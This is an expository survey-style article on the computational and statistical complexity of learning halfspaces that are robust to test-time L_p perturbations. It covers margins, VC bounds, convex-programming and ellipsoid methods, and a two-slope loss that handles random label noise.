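# Learning adversarially robust halfspaces: computational complexity and efficient algorithms

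## Halfspaces, adversarial perturbations and why robustness is a margin

A halfspace is a classifier with a flat boundary that labels points +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in d dimensions. Given an input x made of d numbers, a halfspace returns sign(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a list of d weights and ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is the weighted sum. Some authors add a threshold t and use sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t). When t = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous. Halfspaces are also called linear classifiers or linear threshold functions. For example, a spam filter that adds up points for suspicious words and compares the total with a cutoff is a halfspace.

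Research on learning halfspaces from examples goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron algorithm of 1958 and continues today. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes halfspaces as one of the most basic classes in supervised learning and finds computational barriers to learning them when an adversary corrupts the labels, even if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

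Adversarial examples are small, carefully chosen changes to an input that make a trained classifier give the wrong label. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions imperceptible noise in a photograph and small stickers on a traffic sign. Stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences, and provable defences were hard to scale to large networks. Theorists therefore returned to simple classifiers, where they could study precisely what robust learning requires. In this theory, the adversary changes inputs only at test time, though the training labels may contain errors for other reasons.

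### The learning problem

For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains the points to which the adversary may move x. The usual choice is a ball of radius γ around x in some L_p norm, where ‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). The L_2 norm is ordinary length. The L_∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate, so an L_∞ ball lets the adversary shift every pixel of an image by up to γ at once.

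Examples (x, y) come independently from an unknown distribution D, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. The robust risk of a classifier h is

R_U(h) = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

A classifier makes a robust error on an example if x lies on the wrong side of the boundary, or if it lies on the right side but so close that the adversary can push it across. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

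A learner can't compute the robust risk directly, because D is unknown. It has only a sample of m examples, so the obvious approach is to pick the halfspace that minimizes the number of sample points the adversary can cause it to misclassify. This is robust empirical risk minimization, or robust ERM. Adversarial training, the most successful defence in practice, is a heuristic version that fits a model to perturbed copies of the training data.

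A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, its robust risk is within ε of a stated target. (Here δ is the failure probability, although it denotes a perturbation elsewhere.) The learner is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in d and 1/ε. At d = 100, a polynomial running time of d³ is a million steps, while an exponential running time of 2^d is about 10³⁰. The polynomial in a theorem often also includes a few other quantities, such as the number of bits in the data or, with noisy labels, 1/γ.

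### Four assumptions about the labels

How hard the problem is depends mostly on where the labels come from.

In the realizable case, some halfspace has zero robust risk, which is a stronger condition than linear separability. If a positive and a negative example are less than 2γ apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, so no classifier, linear or not, can be robust on both.

Random classification noise starts from a realizable problem and flips each label independently with the same probability η < 1/2. The original halfspace h* then has robust risk exactly η. It is wrong whenever the label was flipped, since the adversary may leave x unchanged, and it is right on every perturbation otherwise. No classifier can do better, so *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) sets the target at η + ε. The running time of its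 algorithm may grow with 1/(1 − 2η), which is reasonable because the labels become closer to coin tosses as η approaches 1/2.

Massart noise lets the probability of flipping a label vary from point to point, up to η. This means less noise on average than a constant rate of η, but the learner can no longer assume that the errors are spread evenly.

The agnostic setting makes no assumptions about the labels, which can be wrong in any pattern, including one designed to mislead the algorithm. The learner only has to compete with the best halfspace. Each of these settings includes the earlier ones as special cases. Random classification noise with η = 0 is the realizable case, and Massart noise with a constant rate is random classification noise.

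A proper learner for halfspaces must return a halfspace, while an improper learner may return any classifier it can evaluate efficiently, such as a majority vote over many halfspaces or the sign of a polynomial, as long as its risk compares well with that of the best halfspace. In ordinary learning theory, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor. With a test-time adversary, the same requirement can make learning impossible. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) built a very simple class of classifiers that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

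### Few examples are enough

Halfspaces avoid that problem because their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the plane, halfspaces can produce all eight labelings of three points that are not on one line, but no set of four points can be labeled in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1. The number of examples needed for learning grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

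The relevant class for robust learning is instead the robust loss class. For each halfspace, it contains the function that assigns 1 to an example if the adversary can get it misclassified and 0 if not. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, proved that this class is not much richer than the halfspaces themselves. Suppose U(x) = x + B for a closed, convex set B that is symmetric about the origin, such as an L_p ball with p ≥ 1. Then the robust loss class has VC dimension at most d + 1, and exactly d + 1 when B is an ordinary bounded ball.

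Their short proof uses the signed distance from x to the boundary, measured in units of B, which is positive if the halfspace labels x correctly and negative if not. Let ‖w‖_* be the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over δ in B. The signed distance is then y(⟨w, x⟩ − t)/‖w‖_*, and the halfspace is robustly correct on the example exactly when this exceeds 1. Rescaling w and t together so that ‖w‖_* = 1 makes the signed distance linear in the d + 1 numbers (w, t).

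Take n examples and list their n signed distances as a vector z. As the halfspace varies, z stays inside a linear subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n is d + 2 or more, some nonzero vector u is perpendicular to that whole subspace, and after a change of sign, if necessary, the entries of u add up to at least zero. For every halfspace, therefore,

Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − 1) = −Σ uᵢ ≤ 0.

Suppose a halfspace is robustly correct on exactly the examples where uᵢ is positive. Then every term of the sum is at least zero and at least one is strictly positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no halfspace produces that pattern of successes and failures, and therefore no set of d + 2 examples admits all patterns. The adversary affects this argument only through the 1 in zᵢ − 1. Replacing that 1 with 0 gives the classical proof for halfspaces without an adversary.

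Geometrically, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) points out that widening the positive side of a halfspace by the perturbation ball gives another halfspace with the same w and a shifted threshold. The adversary therefore turns one flat boundary into two parallel flat boundaries, one for each label.

Montasser and colleagues conclude from the VC bound that a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is large enough for the empirical robust risk of every halfspace to be simultaneously within ε of its true robust risk. The halfspace with the lowest empirical robust risk then has a true robust risk within 2ε of the best halfspace's. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 40,000 examples, up to a constant factor. Fewer examples are enough when the labels are clean. Without an adversary, the standard bound in this realizable case is about d/ε up to a logarithmic factor, and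 there is a matching lower bound. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) presents both. The VC bound gives the same rate for robust halfspaces.

Cullina and colleagues also give a class for which the adversary does make learning statistically harder. The inputs are the points of a d-dimensional integer grid, and each classifier labels a single grid point +1 and everything else −1. No classifier gives +1 to two points, so the VC dimension is 1. If the adversary can move each coordinate by one step, the VC dimension of the robust loss rises to at least d.

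For classes like this, robust ERM on its own may need far more data or fail outright. Two results from 2026 show that an improper learner can avoid this problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, run robust ERM on many random subsamples and combine the results by a vote. For every class of VC dimension d and every perturbation map, order d/ε examples suffice in the realizable case and order d/ε² in the agnostic case, the same as with no adversary. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently reached the realizable rate with a similar vote and concluded that, in the realizable case, an efficient algorithm for robust ERM is enough for efficient robust learning.

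So the main obstacle to learning halfspaces is computation rather than data. A standard counting lemma limits the number of different error patterns that halfspaces in d dimensions can produce on m examples to about (em/(d+1))^(d+1), where e ≈ 2.718. Trying every pattern is manageable in two or three dimensions, but infeasible for d = 100 and m = 10,000, where the bound is around 10²⁴⁵.

### From robustness to margin

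Searching more cleverly requires a better description of what the adversary can do, and for L_p balls there is an exact one. Take a homogeneous halfspace w and an example (x, y). The halfspace is right on the perturbed point x + δ when y⟨w, x + δ⟩ is positive. (If the value is exactly zero, count it as an error.) The adversary wants this number as small as possible, and since

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩,

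only the last term is under its control.

Let q be the exponent with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L_q norm is the dual of the L_p norm: for p = 2 it is L_2 again, and for p = ∞ it is L_1, the sum of absolute values. Hölder's inequality states that |⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, so a perturbation of size γ can lower the sum by at most γ‖w‖_q. It can also lower it by exactly that much. When ‖w‖_q = 1 and p is greater than 1, the perturbation with coordinates

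δᵢ = −yγ · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1)

has L_p norm γ and ⟨w, δ⟩ = −yγ. Under L_2 this is a move straight towards the boundary. Under L_∞ it shifts every coordinate with a nonzero weight by the full γ, each in its harmful direction. (For p = 1 the best attack spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight.) The worst case over the ball is therefore

min y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖_q, the minimum running over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ γ.

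The adversary succeeds exactly when the right-hand side is zero or negative, which is to say when

y⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖_q ≤ γ.

The quantity on the left is the example's margin, its signed distance from the boundary in the L_p norm. The share of examples with margin at most γ is the γ-margin error of w, which equals the robust risk of w at radius γ by the calculation above. Montasser and colleagues prove this as a lemma for their noise-tolerant algorithm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, call it a "simple but crucial observation" and state all their results in terms of margins. For a halfspace with threshold t, ⟨w, x⟩ − t replaces ⟨w, x⟩ in the formula. The threshold does not enter the norm because the adversary cannot change it.

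The identity is useful because learning theorists were studying large-margin halfspaces long before adversarial examples were discovered, and their algorithms and lower bounds also apply to robustness. For example, when the data are separable, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) identifies the most robust linear separator under L_2 perturbations as the max-margin classifier, whose closest training point is as far from the boundary as possible.

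The size of the perturbation a halfspace can tolerate depends on the norm used to measure it. For example, let w = (3, 4), x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1, so ⟨w, x⟩ = 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The L_2 norm of w is 5, so the predicted label stays correct under every L_2 perturbation shorter than 2.3/5 = 0.46. For L_∞ perturbations, the margin is divided by ‖w‖₁ = 7 instead, and the safe radius drops to 2.3/7, about 0.329.

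Carrying out the attack confirms the L_2 figure. The worst direction is −(0.6, 0.8), and a step of length 0.46 takes x to (0.224, −0.168), which is on the boundary because 3 · 0.224 − 4 · 0.168 = 0. The L_∞ attack lowers both coordinates by 0.329 and reaches the boundary at about (0.171, −0.129). So at γ = 0.4, this halfspace is robust on this example against an L_2 adversary but not against an L_∞ adversary.

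The halfspace with w = (1, 0) does better on the same point. The sum is 0.5 and both norms of w are 1, so the safe radius is 0.5 against both L_2 and L_∞ perturbations. The improvement is larger for L_∞ because a weight vector concentrated on few coordinates has a small L_1 norm relative to its L_2 norm. When all d weights are equal, the L_1 norm is √d times the L_2 norm, so the safe L_∞ radius is the safe L_2 radius divided by √d. But a learner must choose one halfspace for all the examples, and the others may need the second coordinate.

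### The problem in its final form

The attack radius γ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs, since multiplying both by ten leaves the problem unchanged. Both 2020 papers use the convention that the inputs lie in the unit L_p ball, ‖x‖_p ≤ 1, and that w satisfies ‖w‖_q ≤ 1. By Hölder's inequality, ⟨w, x⟩ then lies between −1 and 1, so γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the attack radius as a fraction of the largest possible margin. Allowing ‖w‖_q to be less than 1 does no harm, because if y⟨w, x⟩ exceeds γ for such a w, it exceeds γ by more once w is scaled up to norm 1.

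The convention affects how to read the theorems, because many running times grow quickly with 1/γ. An image of 784 pixels with values between −1 and 1 already lies in the unit L_∞ ball, so a shift of 0.05 per pixel is γ = 0.05. The same image can have L_2 length 28, the square root of 784, so it must be divided by 28 to fit into the unit L_2 ball. An L_2 attack of length 1.4 in pixel units then also becomes γ = 0.05.

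OPT_γ denotes the smallest γ-margin error that any halfspace achieves, which is also the smallest robust risk at radius γ. Given m examples in the unit ball, robust ERM then amounts to finding a w with ‖w‖_q ≤ 1 that minimizes the number of examples with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≤ γ.

The problem no longer involves an adversary or a search over perturbations, and the remaining difficulty is minimizing the count. Each example contributes 0 or 1, switching when its margin crosses γ, so a small change in w usually leaves the count unchanged and gives gradient-based algorithms no slope to follow. If some w brings the count to zero, we can find one by solving m linear inequalities in w, which is easy. Finding the minimum is NP-hard when the labels are arbitrary.

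## When some halfspace is robust on all the data: convex optimization solves the problem

For L_p balls, the margin formula turns each training example into a single condition on w. Other adversaries have no such formula. For example, if the adversary can rotate a photograph, the perturbation set U(x) is not a ball. To be robust on an example (x, y), w must then satisfy the linear inequality y⟨w, z⟩ > 0 for every z in U(x), which usually means infinitely many inequalities. In the realizable case, some w satisfies all of them on all m training examples. Montasser and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find such a w in polynomial time if there is a fast procedure for one geometric task involving U(x).

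### The robust halfspaces form a convex set

Call w a solution if y⟨w, z⟩ > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x). If w₁ and w₂ are both solutions and α lies between 0 and 1, then

y⟨αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, z⟩ = α·y⟨w₁, z⟩ + (1 − α)·y⟨w₂, z⟩ > 0,

so every weighted average of two solutions is a solution. In other words, the solution set is convex, whatever the shape of U(x).

This argument works only if some halfspace makes no robust errors. Suppose the sample contains the one-dimensional input x = 1 twice, once labeled + and once labeled −. Then w = 1 and w = −1 each make one error, the fewest possible, but their midpoint w = 0 gets both examples wrong. So when labels conflict, the best halfspaces need not form a convex set, and the methods below no longer apply.

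The inequalities are also linear in z. The score ⟨w, z⟩ at a weighted average of several points is the same weighted average of their scores, so a halfspace that labels those points correctly also labels their average correctly. Therefore w is robust on U(x) exactly when it is robust on the convex hull of U(x), the smallest convex set containing it. For example, if the adversary can replace an image with any of ten shifted copies, the hull also contains blurry blends of the copies. Even if an attacker can't submit a blend, a halfspace that is right on the copies is also right on the blends. A classifier with a curved boundary lacks this property, but for halfspaces we can assume from now on that U(x) is convex.

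### From a separation oracle to a robust halfspace

A separation oracle for U(x) is a procedure that takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a vector c such that ⟨c, z′⟩ ≤ ⟨c, z⟩ for every z′ in U(x). All of U(x) then lies on one side of the hyperplane through z perpendicular to c. For an L_2 ball around x, c = z − x works. For an L_∞ ball of radius γ around x, the procedure checks each coordinate. If zᵢ is more than γ above xᵢ, it returns the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and if zᵢ is more than γ below xᵢ, it returns the negative of that vector.

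The ellipsoid method uses such an oracle to find a point in a convex set K. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains K and passes its centre to the oracle. If the centre is in K, the search ends. Otherwise the vector c rules out one half of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume. Each round multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). If b bits suffice to write the numbers involved, the logarithm of the volume starts at order db and the search can stop once it reaches order −db. That takes about d · db = d²b rounds. Montasser and colleagues use this bound of O(d²b) oracle calls, with O(d⁴b) total running time.

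The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method at two levels. The inner level is a certifier that takes a halfspace w and an example (x, y) and either confirms that w labels every point of U(x) correctly or returns a z in U(x) that w mislabels. The mislabeled points of U(x) are those with y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0, and they form a convex set. To separate a point z from this set, the algorithm first calls the oracle for U(x). If z is outside U(x), the oracle returns a vector c that separates them. If z is in U(x) but w labels it correctly, then c = yw separates them, because y⟨w, z⟩ is positive at z and at most zero at every mislabeled point. The ellipsoid method uses these vectors to search for a mislabeled point, and if it finds none, w is robust on that example.

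The outer level searches over weight vectors. For each candidate w, the algorithm runs the certifier on every training example. If w passes on all of them, it is a solution. Otherwise, the certifier returns a perturbed point z with y⟨w, z⟩ ≤ 0. Every solution w′ satisfies y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, so the vector yz defines a hyperplane that separates w from all the solutions. The ellipsoid method uses this hyperplane as a cut and reaches a robust halfspace after O(d²b) candidates.

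For example, take the training points (1, 0) labeled + and (−1, 0) labeled −, an L_∞ adversary with radius 0.3, and the candidate w = (1, 4). The scores are 1 and −1, so both labels are right. But the L_1 norm of w is 5, so the adversary can lower the first score by 0.3 · 5 = 1.5. It moves (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.3), where the score is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Every robust w must therefore satisfy

0.7w₁ − 0.3w₂ > 0,

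which rules out (1, 4) and every other vector with w₂ ≥ (7/3)w₁. Attacking the negative point gives the same inequality, since the two points are mirror images.

Suppose the method is searching a disc of radius 5 around (1, 4). It keeps the half-disc in the direction of (0.7, −0.3), encloses it in an ellipse with 77% of the disc's area, and moves to the ellipse's centre, at about (2.53, 3.34). This vector gives (1, 0) a score of 2.53. The adversary can lower the score by at most 0.3 · 5.88 = 1.76, which leaves 0.77. By symmetry the other point is safe too, so the method has found a solution after one cut. The new halfspace tolerates perturbations up to about 0.43, while w = (1, 0) tolerates perturbations up to 1. The ellipsoid method stops at the first solution it finds, whether or not it is the most robust.

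The general algorithm is polynomial but slow. Each candidate needs up to m certifications, and each certification can take order d²b calls to the oracle for U(x), so the total is of order m·d⁴·b². Newer cutting-based methods need only about d separation calls, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to *Quantum algorithms and lower bounds for convex optimization* (2018). These methods are not necessarily practical. *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) reports no known practical implementation of one leading example. The theorem is valuable mainly because it covers so many adversaries. For the common ones, there are better ways to compute the answer.

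### Linear and cone programs for the usual norms

For an L_p ball, the infinite family of inequalities for one example reduces to y⟨w, x⟩ > γ‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. Multiplying w by a positive number does not affect its predictions, so the learner can ask for a difference of at least 1 instead of a strict inequality. For L_∞ perturbations the dual norm is the sum of the |wⱼ|. An extra variable uⱼ for each |wⱼ| makes every constraint linear:

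yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γ(u₁ + … + u_d) ≥ 1 for each example i,

−uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each coordinate j.

This is a linear program with 2d variables and m + 2d constraints. The L_1 adversary also gives a linear program, with one extra variable that bounds the largest |wⱼ|.

For L_2 perturbations, one extra variable s bounds the length of w:

yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − γs ≥ 1 for each example i, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ s.

This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex program that allows constraints on the length of a vector. Standard software solves both types.

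A learner that does not know γ in advance can minimize ‖w‖_q subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i. The smallest margin on the training set is then 1/‖w‖_q, and no other homogeneous halfspace has a larger one. Under L_2 this is the hard-margin support vector machine. In the two-point example, the L_∞ version returns w = (1, 0), the most robust choice.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) had already proved that halfspaces are efficiently learnable against L_∞ perturbations in the realizable case. Its convex program gives each example a number rᵢ, which must be at least the largest drop the adversary can cause in the score yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, and requires the score to be greater than rᵢ. For a halfspace, finding the worst perturbation takes time linear in d. The ellipsoid method then finds a halfspace that is robust at the full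 radius γ.

Their proof also works with a weaker attack procedure. Suppose that whenever an attack of size γ exists, the procedure finds one of size at most κγ, for some κ ≥ 1. The learner then gets a classifier that is robust at radius γ/κ. For halfspaces κ = 1, so the classifier is robust at the full radius γ. Awasthi and colleagues credit earlier work that proved robust training of support vector machines equivalent to certain forms of regularization, so some of this mathematics predates the interest in adversarial examples for deep networks.

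Generic convex solvers can still be inefficient on large data sets, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They propose specialized solvers based on projected gradient descent for classification and repeated ridge regression for regression.

The running times above depend on the bit length b. Montasser and colleagues remarked in 2020 that this was unavoidable even without an adversary, unless linear programming had a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one existed was then a famous open problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI published such an algorithm on 24 November 2026. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And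 strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers make the ellipsoid method perform more operations and make each operation slower. The new algorithm avoids the increase in operations for linear programs, and so for robust learning under L_∞ and L_1 perturbations. It does not apply to the L_2 cone program or to perturbation sets that the learner can access only through an oracle.

A learner that does not know U cannot avoid some dependence on b. In a 2023 thesis, Montasser studied learners that can access U only through a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and an example and returns a perturbation that fools the classifier whenever one exists. The outer search described above works in this model because it uses U only through the certifier. For classifiers given by one of n possible cutoffs on a line, Montasser proved that the learner needs on the order of log n oracle calls, even if it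 knows the data distribution. Cutoffs written with b bits can take 2^b values, so the learner needs on the order of b calls.

### Rotations, combined attacks and feature maps

Montasser and colleagues say their theorem covers rotations and translations of images, given a separation oracle. As an image rotates, the list of its pixel values traces a curve, which is not convex. The learner needs an oracle only for the curve's convex hull, and a finite approximation makes this simple. If the adversary can rotate an image by any whole number of degrees from −30 to 30, U(x) has 61 points, so a certifier computes 61 scores and the learner solves a linear program with 61m constraints.

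Several types of attack are equally manageable. If the adversary can choose between an L_∞ perturbation of size γ₁ and an L_2 perturbation of size γ₂, a halfspace is robust if it is robust against each, so the learner imposes both sets of constraints. If the adversary can apply both perturbations to the same input, their worst effects add up, and the condition becomes

y⟨w, x⟩ > γ₁‖w‖₁ + γ₂‖w‖₂,

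which still defines a convex set of weight vectors.

The learned halfspace must be robust on new data as well as on the training data. The VC bound of Cullina and colleagues covers the perturbation sets x + B of the previous section. Rotations do not have that form, because the change they make depends on the image. If each of the m images has k rotated versions, we can apply the counting lemma to all km points. The number of error patterns is then at most about (ekm/(d+1))^(d+1), so the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with k. For infinite sets of other shapes, the learner can use the voting methods from 2026, but these produce a vote over halfspaces rather than a single halfspace.

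The theorem also extends to halfspaces on transformed inputs. A feature map φ turns an input x into a longer list of numbers φ(x), and the classifier is sign(⟨w, φ(x)⟩). For example, with φ(x) = (x, x²), a halfspace in two dimensions can label an interval of the number line positive and everything outside it negative. If the adversary can move x = 0 anywhere between −1 and 1, the perturbed features form the piece of parabola (t, t²) with |t| ≤ 1. Its convex hull is the region between the parabola and the horizontal line at height 1, which has a simple separation oracle. Montasser and colleagues show that the learner needs only an efficient separation oracle for the convex hull of φ(U(x)), however complicated φ(U(x)) is.

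Such an oracle may not exist. For example, if the features are all products xᵢxⱼ of two coordinates, certifying a classifier against L_∞ perturbations means optimizing a quadratic polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues proved that robust learning of quadratic classifiers is also intractable under standard assumptions.

### Computing the robust loss already requires a separation oracle

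Suppose a learner has no separation oracle, but has a fast procedure that takes any halfspace and any example and returns only whether the adversary can cause an error, not the perturbation that causes it. Montasser and colleagues proved that this procedure is enough to build an approximate separation oracle for U(x). Given a point z and any tolerance τ > 0, this oracle either confirms that z is within distance τ of U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x).

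The goal is to find a halfspace that labels all of U(x) positive and z negative. Let K be the set of pairs (w, t) for which sign(⟨w, z′⟩ − t) is positive at every z′ in U(x). K is convex by the same averaging argument as before. One call to the loss procedure with the label + determines whether a given pair is in K.

The ellipsoid method needs separating hyperplanes for K. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) shows how to get one from about d yes-or-no membership tests, up to logarithmic factors. Binary search locates the boundary of the set in a given direction, and comparing its position at nearby points gives the slope of a separating hyperplane. The conversion requires a bounded set that contains a small ball. The learner can make K bounded by limiting the length of (w, t). K also contains a ball if U(x) lies within some distance R of the origin, because when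 t = −1 and w is very small, the halfspace labels all of U(x) positive and still does so after small changes to w and t.

Finally, the ellipsoid method searches K for a halfspace whose score at z is at most −τ/2. If z is more than τ away from U(x), K contains such a halfspace, whose boundary is perpendicular to the segment from z to the nearest point of U(x) and crosses that segment. So if the search finds nothing, z is within τ of U(x). If it finds a halfspace, that halfspace gives the separating hyperplane. The conversion from yes-or-no answers introduces small errors, but with accuracy τ/(4R) every point of U(x) still scores above −τ/2, and therefore above the score of z. The running time is polynomial in d, b, log(1/τ) and log R.

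In their conclusion, Montasser and colleagues say the two theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions for solving robust ERM efficiently, but they prove something weaker. An exact separation oracle is sufficient for finding a robust halfspace, while an approximate one is necessary for computing the robust loss of an arbitrary halfspace. The difference between exact and approximate matters little, since numerical optimization always involves some tolerance. But finding one robust halfspace could be easier than computing the robust loss of every halfspace. Suppose U(x) is a complicated set that fits inside the L_∞ ball of radius 0.1 around x, and some halfspace is robust on the training data against the entire ball. Then the linear program for the ball finds a halfspace that is robust against U, even if computing the robust loss under U is intractable in general. This method fails when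 the data are robustly separable under U but not under the larger ball, and the theorem does not settle whether another method would work there.

Without an efficient approximate oracle, a learner cannot in general check efficiently whether a candidate is robust on even one training example, so it has no efficient test for when to stop. It can use a heuristic attack in place of the certifier, but then it never imposes the constraints for perturbations that the attack misses. Montasser's thesis also analyses learning with such imperfect attackers. In the realizable case, it gives an algorithm whose output resists future attacks by the same attacker. The number of examples and attacks the algorithm needs depends on how many mistakes the best online learner would make. The guarantee does not extend to a stronger attacker, which may find perturbations that the training attacker missed.

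## Random and bounded label noise: a convex loss with two slopes

The methods of the previous section work only if some halfspace satisfies every training constraint. If random classification noise flips each label with probability η = 0.1, about 100 labels in a sample of 1,000 are wrong. The true halfspace w* violates the constraint of every flipped example, so the ellipsoid method discards w* as soon as it uses one of them to make a cut. When examples far outnumber dimensions, usually no w satisfies every constraint, so the linear program has no solution.

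A natural fix is to allow violations but penalize them. The hinge loss on each example is max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/γ), and the learner minimizes the average loss over all w with ‖w‖_q ≤ 1. This problem is convex, and the method works when the labels are clean because w* then has zero loss.

With flipped labels, the hinge loss can mislead the learner. Let z be the score ⟨w, x⟩ multiplied by the true label of x, so that z is positive when w agrees with w*. If z is more than γ, the loss is 0 when the label is right and 1 + z/γ when noise has flipped it, which happens with probability η. The expected loss is therefore η(1 + z/γ), which increases as w classifies x correctly by a larger margin.

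For example, let half the inputs be at (1, 0) and half at (0.06, 0.01), all with true label +1, and let η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 under L_2 perturbations. The halfspace w* = (1, 0) has scores 1 and 0.06, so it is robust at radius γ on both inputs. But its average hinge loss is 1.16, of which 1.05 comes from flipped labels at (1, 0). The minimizer of this loss is about (0.05, 0.999), with a loss of 0.50 and scores of 0.05 and 0.013. An adversary can fool it at (0.06, 0.01) with a shift of 0.013. At radius 0.025 its robust error is 0.55, compared with 0.1 for w*.

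### The two-slope loss

Montasser and colleagues cancel this effect by giving correct examples a small reward that grows with their distance from the boundary. With s = y⟨w, x⟩, their loss is

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ,

φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the hinge loss. For any λ up to 1/2 the slope is steeper below γ than above it, so φ is convex. The right λ is slightly larger than the noise rate:

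λ = (εγ/2 + η)/(1 + εγ).

For η = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, this is 0.11/1.02, or about 0.108. A correct example with s = 0.6 then has a loss of −0.216, a marginal one with s = 0.1 has 0.446, and a wrong one with s = −0.6 has 3.569.

The next table shows how this loss behaves once noise flips a tenth of the labels.

| Score z against the true label | φ if the label is right | φ if noise flipped it | Average φ | Average hinge loss |
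|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.431 | 5.353 | 0.147 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.216 | 3.569 | 0.163 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.784 | 0.178 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.446 | 1.338 | 0.535 | 0.6 |
| −0.6 | 3.569 | −0.216 | 3.190 | 3.6 |

Beyond γ, the average hinge loss triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while the average of φ falls slightly. The slope of that average is (η − λ)/γ, which would be zero if λ equaled η but is negative because λ is slightly larger. In the two-input example, the minimizer of φ with λ = 0.102 is about (1, 0.01), which is robust at radius γ on both inputs.

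### From a small loss to a small robust error

With the usual scaling (‖x‖_p ≤ 1 and ‖w*‖_q = 1), the proof assumes that every input has a score of more than γ in absolute value under w*. Write C = λ + η − 2λη. Averaged over the label noise, the loss on an input is

C − (λ − η)z/γ,

plus an extra penalty if z ≤ γ. For z between −γ and γ, the penalty is (1 − η)(1 − 2λ)(1 − z/γ), and it keeps growing as z falls further.

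The first lemma bounds the average loss G(w) from below. Since z is at most 1, the first part is at least C − (λ − η)/γ. On every input with z ≤ γ/2, the factor 1 − z/γ is at least 1/2. So

G(w) ≥ C − (λ − η)/γ + ½(1 − η)(1 − 2λ) · Pr[z ≤ γ/2].

The second lemma bounds the loss of the true halfspace from above. Under w*, z exceeds γ on every input, so there is no extra penalty and

G(w*) ≤ C − (λ − η).

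Now suppose the learner finds a w whose loss is within λ − η of the loss of w*. Putting the two bounds together gives

(1 − η) · Pr[z ≤ γ/2] ≤ 2(λ − η)/(γ(1 − 2λ)) = ε,

where the last equality is the reason for the odd-looking formula for λ. With the numbers above, it reads 2 · 0.00784/(0.2 · 0.784) = 0.1. At radius γ/2, w makes a robust error only if noise flipped the label, which has probability η, or if the label is right and z ≤ γ/2, which has probability at most ε. The robust error is therefore at most η + ε.

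This guarantee holds at radius γ/2, although w* is robust at γ. The first lemma needs the smaller radius because, when z is just below γ, the extra penalty is close to zero, so a small loss does not limit how many such inputs there are. Montasser and colleagues remark that the same argument works at radius (1 − c)γ for any constant c > 0. The penalty on a violation is then at least a fraction c instead of one half, so the learner has to get closer to the minimum, and the number of examples grows like 1/c². Going from 0.5γ to 0.9γ requires about 25 times as many examples. The proof does not cover the full radius γ, although their headline theorem does not mention a smaller radius.

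The assumption about labels and margins is essential because, in general, no convex loss is calibrated for robust linear classification. That is, minimizing a convex loss need not minimize the robust error.

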